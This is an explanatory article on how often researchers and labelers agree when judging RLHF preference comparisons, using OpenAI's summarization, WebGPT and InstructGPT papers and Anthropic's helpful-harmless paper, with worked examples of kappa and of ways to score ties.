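# How often researchers agree with one another when labeling preference data for RLHF

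## What is a researcher-researcher agreement rate, and why is it measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments. Chatbot developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. In a preference comparison, a person sees two or more model outputs for the same prompt and picks the best. Most of the people who do this are hired labelers, but the researchers who designed the task sometimes judge the same comparisons. The researcher-researcher agreement rate is how often two of these researchers choose the same output in the same comparison.

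### From comparisons to a trained model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at the AI company OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, in three steps. Labelers first compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The team then trained a reward model, a second model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number as a score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them predicts which summary the labeler chose:

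probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In the last step, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward summaries that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a model on answers that labelers had written, then used the same sequence to build InstructGPT, which follows many kinds of instructions.

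The reward model learns from the labelers' choices, so the quality of those choices matters a good deal. Random slips partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but if many labelers share a habit, the reward model learns it as part of what makes a summary good.

### Why teams compare labelers with themselves

A company that pays people to sort photographs of cats and dogs can check their work by including some photographs whose subject it already knows. Most preference comparisons can't be checked this way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wrote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, that their questions lacked "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the outputs were similar, as they were in much of the training data. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred output only has to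 be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

A program can check some responses, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. But for summaries and open-ended chat, human feedback is normally the only source of truth about the objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only methods where this is the case.

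Preference labeling has no answer key, so in practice the researchers' judgment usually serves as the standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they had too little time to make all the comparisons themselves. The 2019 project had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor, so in 2020 the team trained its labelers to match the researchers' choices and kept checking that they did. Ouyang and colleagues caution that InstructGPT partly reflects their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered the labelers' questions about edge cases. They do not claim that researchers are the right people to set the standard.

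Once researchers and labelers have judged some of the same comparisons, a team can compute three rates. Labeler-researcher agreement is how often a labeler and a researcher choose the same output, and it is the natural figure for judging whether a labeler is doing the job. Labeler-labeler agreement is how often two labelers choose the same output. It is easy to collect, because the team only has to send some comparisons to more than one labeler. Researcher-researcher agreement is how often two researchers choose the same output. Few papers report it, and it takes more of the team's own time because both researchers have to judge the same comparisons separately.

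Labeler-researcher agreement is hard to interpret without the researcher-researcher rate. Suppose a labeler matches a researcher on 75% of comparisons. If two researchers match each other on 95%, the labeler is missing something the researchers see, and better instructions or a different labeler might help. If two researchers also match on only 75%, the labeler already agrees with the researcher as often as a colleague would, and replacing the labeler would probably gain nothing. Stiennon and colleagues compared a labeler-researcher rate of 77% with a researcher-researcher rate of 73% and judged their labels to be fairly good.

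Agreement between labelers doesn't show whether they are labeling the way the team wanted, because two labelers who rely on the same wrong shortcut will agree very often. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement metrics for language data, James (2026) separates reliability (people apply a scheme consistently) from validity (the scheme captures what it is supposed to capture). Agreement is evidence only of reliability. This applies to researchers too, since James warns that a homogeneous group of experts can agree closely and still share a bias.

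### Percent agreement, chance and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of comparisons on which two people made the same choice, out of those they both judged. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers mark their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the agreement rate counts only which summary each person preferred, so a disagreement counts the same whether the two people were unsure or confident.

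A labeler who picks at random between two outputs will agree with any researcher about 50% of the time. With four outputs, the rate is 25%. In the 2019 project, people chose the best of four outputs, and Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time. That is far above chance for four outputs, though it would be a poor result for two.

Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, puts such figures on one scale, where 0 is what guessing gives and 1 is perfect agreement:

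kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two options, each equally likely by chance, 65% agreement gives a kappa of (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.30. Likewise, 73% gives 0.46 and 77% gives 0.54. With four options, 60% gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47, so by this measure the 2019 and 2020 researchers agreed about equally well, though their raw percentages, 60% and 73%, are 13 points apart. Kappa also shows how far a raw percentage is above chance. On two options, 73% agreement is a little under half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

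Strictly, a conversion that assumes equally likely options gives a statistic called Bennett's S. Cohen's kappa, which papers report far more often, estimates chance agreement from how often each person actually used each label. On preference comparisons the two usually come out close, because neither option wins much more than half the time. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, gives both percent agreement and Cohen's kappa for three pairs of annotators who chose between two options, which allows a check:

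| Percent agreement | Converted, assuming equal chances | Cohen's kappa as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 61.2% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 49.1% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 62.6% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The same raw agreement rate gives a lower kappa when annotators favor the same option, because they agree more often by chance. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators picked option A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. If two people each pick A 70% of the time, they will agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons. An observed agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.46 if each person picked A half the time.

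Whether that discount is fair depends on why the annotators favor one option. If both lazily pick whichever output comes first, the extra agreement is meaningless and kappa is right to remove it. If option A came from a better model and really was better most of the time, kappa removes agreement that reflects real judgments of quality. Kappa becomes useless when nearly every label is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use a person's remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0. On another check they agreed on 97.75% of items, but expected chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was very slightly negative. James calls this the kappa paradox and recommends looking at the distribution of labels along with the coefficient. Preference labels are seldom this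 lopsided if the team shuffles the order of the outputs.

The usual cutoffs for a good kappa also deserve some suspicion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. With two equally likely options, those cutoffs correspond to 80% and 90% agreement, so OpenAI's researchers in 2020 would have missed even the lower one on their own task. James notes that such thresholds have never been generally accepted and reports the objection that they are too rigid for subjective work. That objection seems right here, because a kappa of 0.46 between two people who wrote the instructions together is more likely to reflect close calls than carelessness, though we can't be sure from the kappa alone.

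### Three ways to score a tie

Some interfaces allow ties, and others force a choice. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale, whose middle point is a tie, and an eight-point scale, which has no middle point. The four-way choice in the 2019 project had no tie option either. When ties are allowed, researchers have to decide how to count cases where one person calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and the method varies across published papers.

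Two people who judge the same 100 comparisons might pick the same output on 60 and opposite outputs on 20, with only one of them calling a tie on 15 and both calling a tie on 5.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every comparison with a tie | 60 / 80 | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Half credit when only one person calls a tie | (60 + 5 + 7.5) / 100 | 72.5% | 51% | 0.44 |
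| Count a tie as a third answer | (60 + 5) / 100 | 65% | 40% | 0.42 |

The people and their judgments are the same in every row. The chance levels assume that each person calls a tie on one comparison in eight, which is the average in this example, and otherwise picks each output equally often. Correcting for chance narrows the spread but doesn't remove it, because two people who rank outputs the same way can still disagree about when a difference is too small to matter.

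Stiennon and colleagues excluded ties, meaning any comparison on which either person expressed indifference. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, counted a neutral label against a non-neutral one as 50% agreement. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, defined the same idea as "tie-discounted accuracy". Two annotators earn one point if they agree, half a point if exactly one of them calls a tie, and nothing otherwise. Under that wording, two ties count as agreement and earn the full point, as in the table.

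Two later papers give the rate both with and without ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected votes on chatbot answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, these judges agreed with one another 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third answer and 81% of the time when ties were excluded. Excluding ties also raises the agreement expected by chance, from 33% (assuming all three answers are equally likely) to 50%. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), which studied models that take images as well as text, found the same 18-point gap among PhD students.

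A gap that wide is a reason to be careful with any rate that excludes ties. The comparisons people call ties are often the hard ones, so dropping them leaves an easier set. In Zheng and colleagues' data, excluding ties reduces the count behind the human agreement rate by a third, from 721 to 479. A rough estimate from those counts puts the rate under the half-credit rule at about 75%. The same set of votes can therefore be reported as 63%, 75% or 81% agreement, depending on how ties are handled.

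People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one annotator never called a tie and another called one on 25.7% of comparisons, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group's consensus. If a tie counts as a third answer, the agreement rate between those two annotators can't exceed about 74%, however similar their taste. If they get half credit when only one of them calls a tie, the limit is about 87%. Dropping ties removes the limit but hides how differently the two annotators use them. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how ties affected it.

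## How often did OpenAI's researchers agree in 2019 and 2020?

OpenAI measured how much its researchers agreed with one another in two projects a year apart, both training models to summarize Reddit posts. Six of the 2020 paper's nine authors had also worked on the 2019 paper. The kappa between researchers was about the same both times, but labelers and researchers agreed poorly in 2019 and well in 2020, after the team changed how it hired, trained and checked labelers.

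### The 2019 rates

Ziegler and colleagues trained models on four tasks and measured agreement on two of them. In the sentiment task, people read an excerpt from a book and chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. In the summarization task, they chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. The labelers came from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and worked from a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 example comparisons that the researchers had labeled.

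While collecting the data, the team sent 5% of the comparisons to five different labelers each. Afterwards it took 100 of these, and two researchers labeled every one. All the outputs in this sample came from the original language model, before any training on human feedback. An appendix gives the results:

| Who made the two choices | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
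| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| Two random guessers | 25% | 25% |

The appendix doesn't specify whether the researchers labeled 100 comparisons for each task or 100 in total. The margins suggest 100 for each, because at 62% agreement the standard error is about 5 points for 100 independent comparisons and about 7 points for 50.

On sentiment, labelers matched researchers more often than they matched one another, as we would expect if everyone was applying the same standard and labelers made more mistakes. On Reddit summaries, labelers matched one another more often than they matched researchers, which may mean they shared a standard that the researchers didn't. But that difference is only 8 points and, with 100 comparisons, could be due to chance, so the table alone is weak evidence of a separate standard.

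### A mismatch between the main text and the table

In the main text of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that researchers agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. In the appendix table, those two numbers are the agreement rates between two labelers, and the researcher-labeler rates are 44% on sentiment and 38% on Reddit summaries. The rates must be mislabeled in either the text or the table.

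The table is more likely to be right. Both of its rows that involve a researcher have margins of 5 points, which fits the 100 comparisons the researchers labeled. The row with 38% and 46% has margins of 2 points. A margin that small would require about 600 independent comparisons, and the labelers had judged far more material than the researchers. This evidence is indirect, since five labelers answered each comparison and the paper doesn't explain how it calculated the margins.

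The main text's figures suggest that labelers understood summarization better than sentiment. In the table, they did worse on summarization, at only 13 points above guessing. The table's figures are safer to quote because they fit the rest of the paper, which describes trouble with the summaries and good results on sentiment.

### Why the labelers and researchers disagreed

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labels contained "a significant amount of signal" but weren't as good as the researchers' own. They thought data quality was the limiting factor in the project.

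The problem was clearest in the summaries. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers still preferred its Reddit summaries to the ones people had written in 96% of cases. They even preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The researchers had wanted a model that could put a post into new words. Their explanation was that labelers could work quickly if they mainly checked whether a summary copied its source.

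The labelers' instructions told them to penalize inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the model that copied were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Some of the disagreement therefore probably arose because the researchers cared about copying and the instructions left it out.

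Scale's quality checks didn't catch the problem. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then hid these as tests in the work of a larger group of freelancers and removed the people who did badly. It only sometimes checked answers against the researchers' own labels. Such tests can catch careless work but will miss a habit that the trusted labelers share. The test comparisons also all came from the original model, so they looked less and less like the real work as training changed the outputs.

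The pace of data collection made this worse. The team collected labels while the model was training, with a typical turnaround of about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's post about the project. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, training might already have used some of that person's labels. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

Low agreement among the researchers also made poor labelers harder to spot. On 20 sentiment comparisons, a labeler with a researcher's judgment would agree with a researcher on about 12, and an average Scale labeler would agree on about 9. Either count typically varies by about 2 by chance, so 20 comparisons are too few to reliably tell the two labelers apart.

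Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed the task itself. To choose among four summaries with different flaws, a person must decide how much each flaw matters, and the researchers wrote that even they found this hard to do consistently. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagreed about its worst flaw might still accept that each had found a real one.

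### What the team changed in 2020

For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues still had labelers compare options, but cut the number from four to two. They also switched from collecting labels during training to collecting them in large batches, and retrained the models on everything collected so far after each batch. This gave them time to look at the labels before using them.

The researchers first made many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The 2019 instructions for Reddit summaries listed three things that make a summary good and one that makes it bad. In the new instructions, the researchers described six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post. They warned that there were no fixed rules for weighing one quality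 against another, which labelers were to learn from practice and feedback.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through outside vendors. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which gave labelers less reason to take shortcuts.

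The interface also slowed labelers down by having them write their interpretation of each summary before they saw the post. Stiennon and colleagues found that this exposed ambiguities that people tend to miss once they have read the post.

The checks continued after training. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could see who disagreed with whom and show labelers those cases. Researchers sometimes labeled comparisons too and calculated how often each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss disagreements on a video call. The team fired the weakest performers and kept the good ones for the whole project. Collecting the training data took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of researchers' time.

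The 2019 team had treated the labelers' preference for copied text over human-written summaries as a sign that something was wrong. In 2020 the new labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues read the labelers' work when a result looked odd. Here they looked at 143 judgments and picked out the 20 in which the labeler had favored the copied sentences most strongly. In 13 of them the human-written summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers decided that the labelers' judgments were reasonable, so some of the 2019 labelers' preference for copied text may also have been sound, at least for news.

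The evidence from Reddit fits the 2019 diagnosis better. Copied sentences beat the human-written summaries almost every time in 2019, but did poorly with the 2020 labelers. By then, however, the team had also removed very short human-written summaries, which were usually bad, from its Reddit data. The copied sentences were therefore compared with better summaries, so we can't credit the whole change to better labeling.

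### The 2020 rates

The paper's main agreement rates, 77% between labelers and researchers and 73% between researchers, both come from a narrow set of comparisons. Both summaries in each pair came from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on human-written summaries but not yet on human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues used this set because the researchers had labeled more of it than of any other. They don't report the number of comparisons, but the researchers' rate has a standard error of 4 points, about what 120 independent comparisons would produce. The researcher-researcher rates for both years therefore seem to come from fairly small samples.

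The paper also has rates for broader sets of comparisons:

| Set of comparisons | Two researchers | A labeler and a researcher | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 73 ± 4% | 77 ± 2% | 69 ± 2% |
| All training data for the reward model | not given | 73 ± 3% | 72% |
| Final comparisons of models with human-written summaries | not given | 73 ± 3% | 73 ± 2% |

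The labeler-researcher agreement rate for the training data is an estimate that gives more weight to labelers who made more comparisons. There is no overall researcher-researcher rate for the training data, only rough figures for particular kinds of pair, from about 65% to about 95%.

The top two rows show that labelers agreed with researchers more often on the narrow set (77%) than across the training data (73%), even though they agreed with one another slightly less on the narrow set, which suggests it was a bit harder. The difference between 77% and 73% is small enough to be chance, and the labelers who shared comparisons with researchers may also have been better than average. The 73% figure is probably the better measure of the dataset's quality. The 77% figure is the right one to compare with the researchers' 73% agreement with one another, because both describe the same kind of pair.

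The paper's introduction says labeler-researcher agreement is "nearly as high as" agreement between researchers, but in the headline figures it is slightly higher. Stiennon and colleagues may have had other comparisons in mind, though they don't publish a pair of rates that matches the phrase.

### The two years on one scale

Kappa allows a rough comparison between the four-option rates of 2019 and the two-option rates of 2020. The 2020 column uses the narrow set:

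| Who made the two choices | 2019, sentiment | 2019, Reddit summaries | 2020, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Agreement between researchers barely changes. Each of those three values has a standard error of 0.07 or 0.08, so the differences between them are not meaningful. The researchers had spent another year on the problem and written much fuller instructions, but they were no more consistent by this measure.

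Labeler-researcher agreement on Reddit summaries rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, far more than chance could explain. It still rose by 0.18 if we use the higher 2019 rate and the lower 2020 rate. The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% for summaries, which converts to 0.28, and the broader 2020 estimate of 73% converts to 0.46.

Peer reviewers had mixed opinions of the labeling work. In the reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, one reviewer found the comparison of researcher and labeler agreement useful for judging the labels. Another objected that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". That reviewer may have meant only that it isn't a new algorithm. But the 2019 team had named data quality as its main limit, and a rise of this size suggests that the work with labelers was worthwhile.

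### How far the comparison can go

Kappa corrects for guessing, but it doesn't make a choice among four summaries equivalent to a choice between two. For example, two researchers might see four summaries, two equally good and two equally bad. If each researcher always chooses a good one but picks between the good ones at random, they will agree 50% of the time, for a kappa of 0.33. If they keep the same preferences but see the summaries two at a time, there are six possible pairs. They will always agree on the four pairs that contain one good and one bad summary, and half the time on the other two. Overall, they will agree 83% of the time, for a kappa of 0.67.

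The effect can also go the other way. If one summary is clearly the best and the other three are equally bad, the researchers will always agree when they see all four, and kappa will be 1. If they see two at a time, they will agree 75% of the time, and kappa will be 0.50. So kappas of 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020 don't show that the researchers were equally consistent in both years, and we can't tell whether the change of format raised or lowered kappa.

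The summaries being compared also changed. The 2019 summaries came from a smaller model with no training in summarization, and when the researchers checked 30 of its Reddit summaries, they found only 6 accurate. The 2020 model had learned from human-written summaries, so its mistakes were probably less obvious, which would make comparisons harder. Its summaries were also shorter, at no more than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 55 to 75 in 2019, which may have made comparisons easier. Leaving out ties probably raised the 2020 rates, while the 2019 format had no tie option.

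Comparing labelers with researchers within the same year is more reliable, because both groups worked in the same format. In 2019 the labeler-researcher kappa was lower than the researcher-researcher kappa by 0.24 on sentiment and 0.31 on summaries. In 2020 it was higher by 0.08. Changes in format or material could have affected the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to have closed it by themselves.

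It is hard to say what closed the gap, because the team changed the timing, instructions, training, pay and checks all at once and didn't test them separately. Selection must have contributed too. The team hired and fired labelers partly on how often they agreed with researchers, so those who remained would have agreed more often even if the training had taught them nothing.

### No researcher rate for the 2021 book project

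OpenAI's next summarization paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), reports how often labelers agreed with one another, but not how often researchers did. The team trained models to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. They reused much of the 2020 project's quality control and many of its labelers. For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 books and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The paper reports "nearly 80%" agreement between labelers on the summaries' relative quality.

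That is agreement between labelers, so it compares with the 72% and 73% from 2020, not with the researchers' 73%. The comparison is still rough, because Wu and colleagues don't explain how they counted equal ratings, and the summaries came from models of very different quality, which would have made some choices easy.

There may be no figure for agreement between researchers because the books take so long to read. Labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read one. At that pace, two researchers would each have had to read for about 480 hours to compare their judgments on all 40 books.

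## What do WebGPT, InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful-harmless paper report?

OpenAI published agreement rates for two more projects, WebGPT in 2021 and InstructGPT in 2022. Anthropic, a competing AI company, followed with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Later writers quote these rates beside those from OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper. But every new rate involves labelers, and none of the three papers states in its text how often its own researchers agreed with one another:

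| Paper | Two researchers | A labeler and a researcher | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT) | not given | 74% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 73 ± 4%, quoted from the 2020 paper | not given | 72.6 ± 1.5% (training labelers), 77.3 ± 1.3% (held-out labelers) |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | not given in the text | about 63% | not given in the text |

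### WebGPT's 100 shared comparisons

WebGPT's answers are about a paragraph long and include references. People compared two answers to the same question, and most of the questions came from a Reddit forum. Nakano and colleagues judged about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeler judge the same ones. Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time.

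These two rates are easier to compare than most because they seem to come from the same comparisons. They show no sign of the problem from 2019, when labelers agreed with one another on Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with researchers. The WebGPT labelers had passed a paid trial of a few hours, in which the researchers checked their work by hand, and most had a university degree.

A comparison took about 10 minutes. In the full procedure, labelers rated how trustworthy each answer's references were and marked how well the references supported each claim. For most of the project, these steps were optional 90% of the time, and only the overall rating was always required. The instructions ranked the criteria for that rating, with unsupported information first. Labelers had to decide only whether a claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, not whether it was true, because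 the researchers expected independent fact-checking to be difficult and subjective. Leaving out fact-checking probably removed one source of disagreement.

WebGPT's 74% isn't directly comparable with the 77% between labelers and researchers in 2020, because the 2020 figure leaves out ties and WebGPT's uses the half-credit rule. WebGPT doesn't report how often one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. If that happened in 20% of cases, and the two never both called a tie, the rate without ties would be (74 − 10) / 80 = 80%. WebGPT's labelers may therefore have agreed with researchers as often as the 2020 labelers did, or slightly more often.

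A second researcher could have independently judged all the shared comparisons in about 17 hours, which would also have given a rate of agreement between researchers. The paper doesn't report whether anyone did this.

### InstructGPT's borrowed 73%

InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Held-out labelers, a separate group who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The paper gives both rates in a single sentence, which doesn't explain how the team counted ties.

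The next sentence quotes, "for comparison", the 73 ± 4% agreement rate among researchers in the 2020 paper. Those researchers were comparing pairs of short Reddit summaries, and the rate doesn't cover InstructGPT's own researchers. Summarization made up only 4.2% of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's comparisons. The largest group, at 45.6%, asked the model to generate text such as stories or advertisements. We don't know how often two researchers would agree about which of two stories is better, and the summarization rate is a poor guide.

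The borrowed 73% figure is also too imprecise to show whether researchers agree with one another more or less often than the labelers do. Its margin of 4 points gives a range of 69% to 77%, which includes the training labelers' rate and falls just short of the held-out labelers' rate.

Ouyang and colleagues call their labelers' agreement rates "quite high" for such a complex task when they explain how they collected the data. Later, when they discuss whose preferences the model reflects, they write that labelers disagree with each other on many examples and give the agreement rate as about 73%. Both descriptions are fair, because 73% is good for a hard task but still means that two labelers choose different outputs more than a quarter of the time.

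The paper gives no labeler-researcher agreement rate for the finished project, although the team used agreement with researchers to choose its labelers. Applicants took a screening test with a cutoff of about 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. That cutoff doesn't show how well the labelers matched the researchers after they were hired.

### Why the unscreened labelers agreed more

The held-out labelers agreed with one another 4.7 percentage points more often than the training labelers, even though they skipped the screening test. Both groups came from the same vendors. The gap is probably too large to be chance. It is more than twice its standard error if the published margins are standard errors, and more than four times if they are 95% intervals, as on the paper's charts. But pairs from the same ranking aren't independent, so the true margins could be wider.

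Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. A possible explanation is that the held-out labelers had easier comparisons. The team hired them to test whether its results held up with new people, so these labelers compared finished models of very different quality. The training labelers' rate may include comparisons made for training, where most outputs came from similar models. In the 2020 project, agreement between labelers was 4 points higher in the final comparisons than on pairs from a single model, which is about the size of the difference in InstructGPT.

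The screening could also have lowered agreement. The team wanted people who could spot harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. A labeler who notices a subtle problem will sometimes disagree with one who misses it. Unscreened labelers might rely more on obvious features, such as which answer is longer, and this would raise their agreement without improving their judgment.

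A change in instructions is another possible explanation. Labelers were to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The training labelers had to unlearn a habit that the held-out labelers never had, and some may have done so more fully than others.

The easier comparisons seem the most likely explanation, since at least some evidence shows that they have an effect of this size. Having both groups judge the same comparisons under the same instructions would settle the question. Until someone does that, the higher rate is no reason to think screening is useless. In any case, held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, so the two groups' overall preferences were similar.

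### Anthropic's 63%

To train a helpful and harmless chat assistant, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of these comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor.

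With two options, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, about half of the 0.54 from 2020. For 320 independent comparisons, the standard error is a little under 3 percentage points, so the gap from 2020 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for their writing, not for their agreement with researchers. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its responses. Writing was easier to check than labels, so they looked at the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They measured these workers' agreement with researchers only afterwards. The low agreement rate counts against their guess but doesn't refute it, because the paper doesn't report the rate for people who wrote badly.

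Anthropic's team also let crowdworkers largely decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data would be as valuable as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. OpenAI's 2020 team had trained its labelers to reproduce the researchers' judgments, so we would expect a lower agreement rate at Anthropic, partly because the two teams put different amounts of effort into getting agreement.

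Other features of the task may have lowered the rate, though the paper doesn't test them. The crowdworkers had written the messages and knew what they wanted from the model, while a researcher reading the conversation later had to guess. Crowdworkers weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A researcher who tried the links might well have chosen the other response. Nearly a third of the dataset was harmlessness comparisons, and two people can easily disagree about which of two bad responses is worse.

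Crowdworkers marked how strong each preference was, and the team discarded comparisons with the weakest rating. This should have raised the agreement rate, because the crowdworker had expressed a reasonably clear preference on each of the 320 comparisons.

Bai and colleagues suspected that they had drawn a poor sample. Their preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) predicted the crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on the sample than on the full test set. This suggests that the sample had closer choices or noisier labels than usual, either of which would also reduce agreement with researchers. If agreement fell by as much as the model's accuracy did, the rate for the full test set would be in the high 60s, still below the comparable OpenAI rates. The sample also came from the earlier part of the data, and the team thought the quality of its crowdworkers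 had probably improved over the project.

Like any labeler-researcher rate, the 63% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two researchers agree. The paper charts agreement between researchers, crowdworkers and the preference model. The accompanying text discusses how often crowdworkers agreed with researchers and how often the model agreed with each group, but neither it nor the caption gives a rate for two researchers.

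### How later papers repeat the rates

Anthropic's paper already compares agreement rates for different pairings. Bai and colleagues call their 63% labeler-researcher agreement poor compared with the 2020 summarization paper and InstructGPT. The 2020 paper also reports a labeler-researcher rate, but the rates InstructGPT reports for its own project are between labelers.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) summarize the 2020 paper, InstructGPT and Anthropic's paper with one range, "annotator-annotator and annotator-researcher agreement rates from 63% to 77%". The range is accurate, but it doesn't show which rate belongs to which pairing. The 63% is between crowdworkers and researchers. The 77% could be the 2020 rate between labelers and researchers or the InstructGPT rate between held-out labelers.

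Casper and colleagues use the range to support their argument that a single reward model can't represent a diverse society, because people want different things. But Anthropic's 63% is the rate of agreement between crowdworkers and the company's staff, so it doesn't show how often the crowdworkers disagreed with one another. The range also leaves out agreement between researchers. Even OpenAI's researchers, a small group with a common aim, disagreed on about 27% of comparisons in 2020, so 73% agreement among labelers isn't by itself evidence of a divided society. Casper and colleagues have other evidence, including a study that found distinct clusters of human feedback.

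*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which tested whether a language model could replace human labelers, gives a narrower range for human agreement. The model's choices matched those in OpenAI's summarization data 78% of the time. For comparison, the paper cites human agreement of 73–77% from the 2020 project. The 77% is the agreement between labelers and researchers. The 73% is ambiguous because the 2020 paper reports that rate for each of the three pairings.

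The language model was compared with labelers' choices, so the closest human benchmark, though not an exact one, is how often a second labeler would have made the same choice, which was 72% across the training data. The model's 78% looks slightly better against that figure, as long as its test comparisons were about as hard as the rest of the data.

In Anthropic's paper, 63% is the agreement rate between annotators and researchers, but Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that Anthropic's researchers observed this rate "among their annotators". They contrast this lower rate with OpenAI, which they say selected annotators who agreed with each other 76% of the time. According to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI's screening test measured agreement with researchers, and the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one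 another 72.6% of the time.

Lodoen and Orchard give an agreement rate between Anthropic's crowdworkers that doesn't appear in the text of Anthropic's paper. Their broader point, that annotators disagree a good deal and companies handle this differently, doesn't depend on the exact rates. Anthropic's rate for agreement between researchers and labelers is also lower than OpenAI's, at 63% compared with 74% for WebGPT and 77% for the 2020 summaries.

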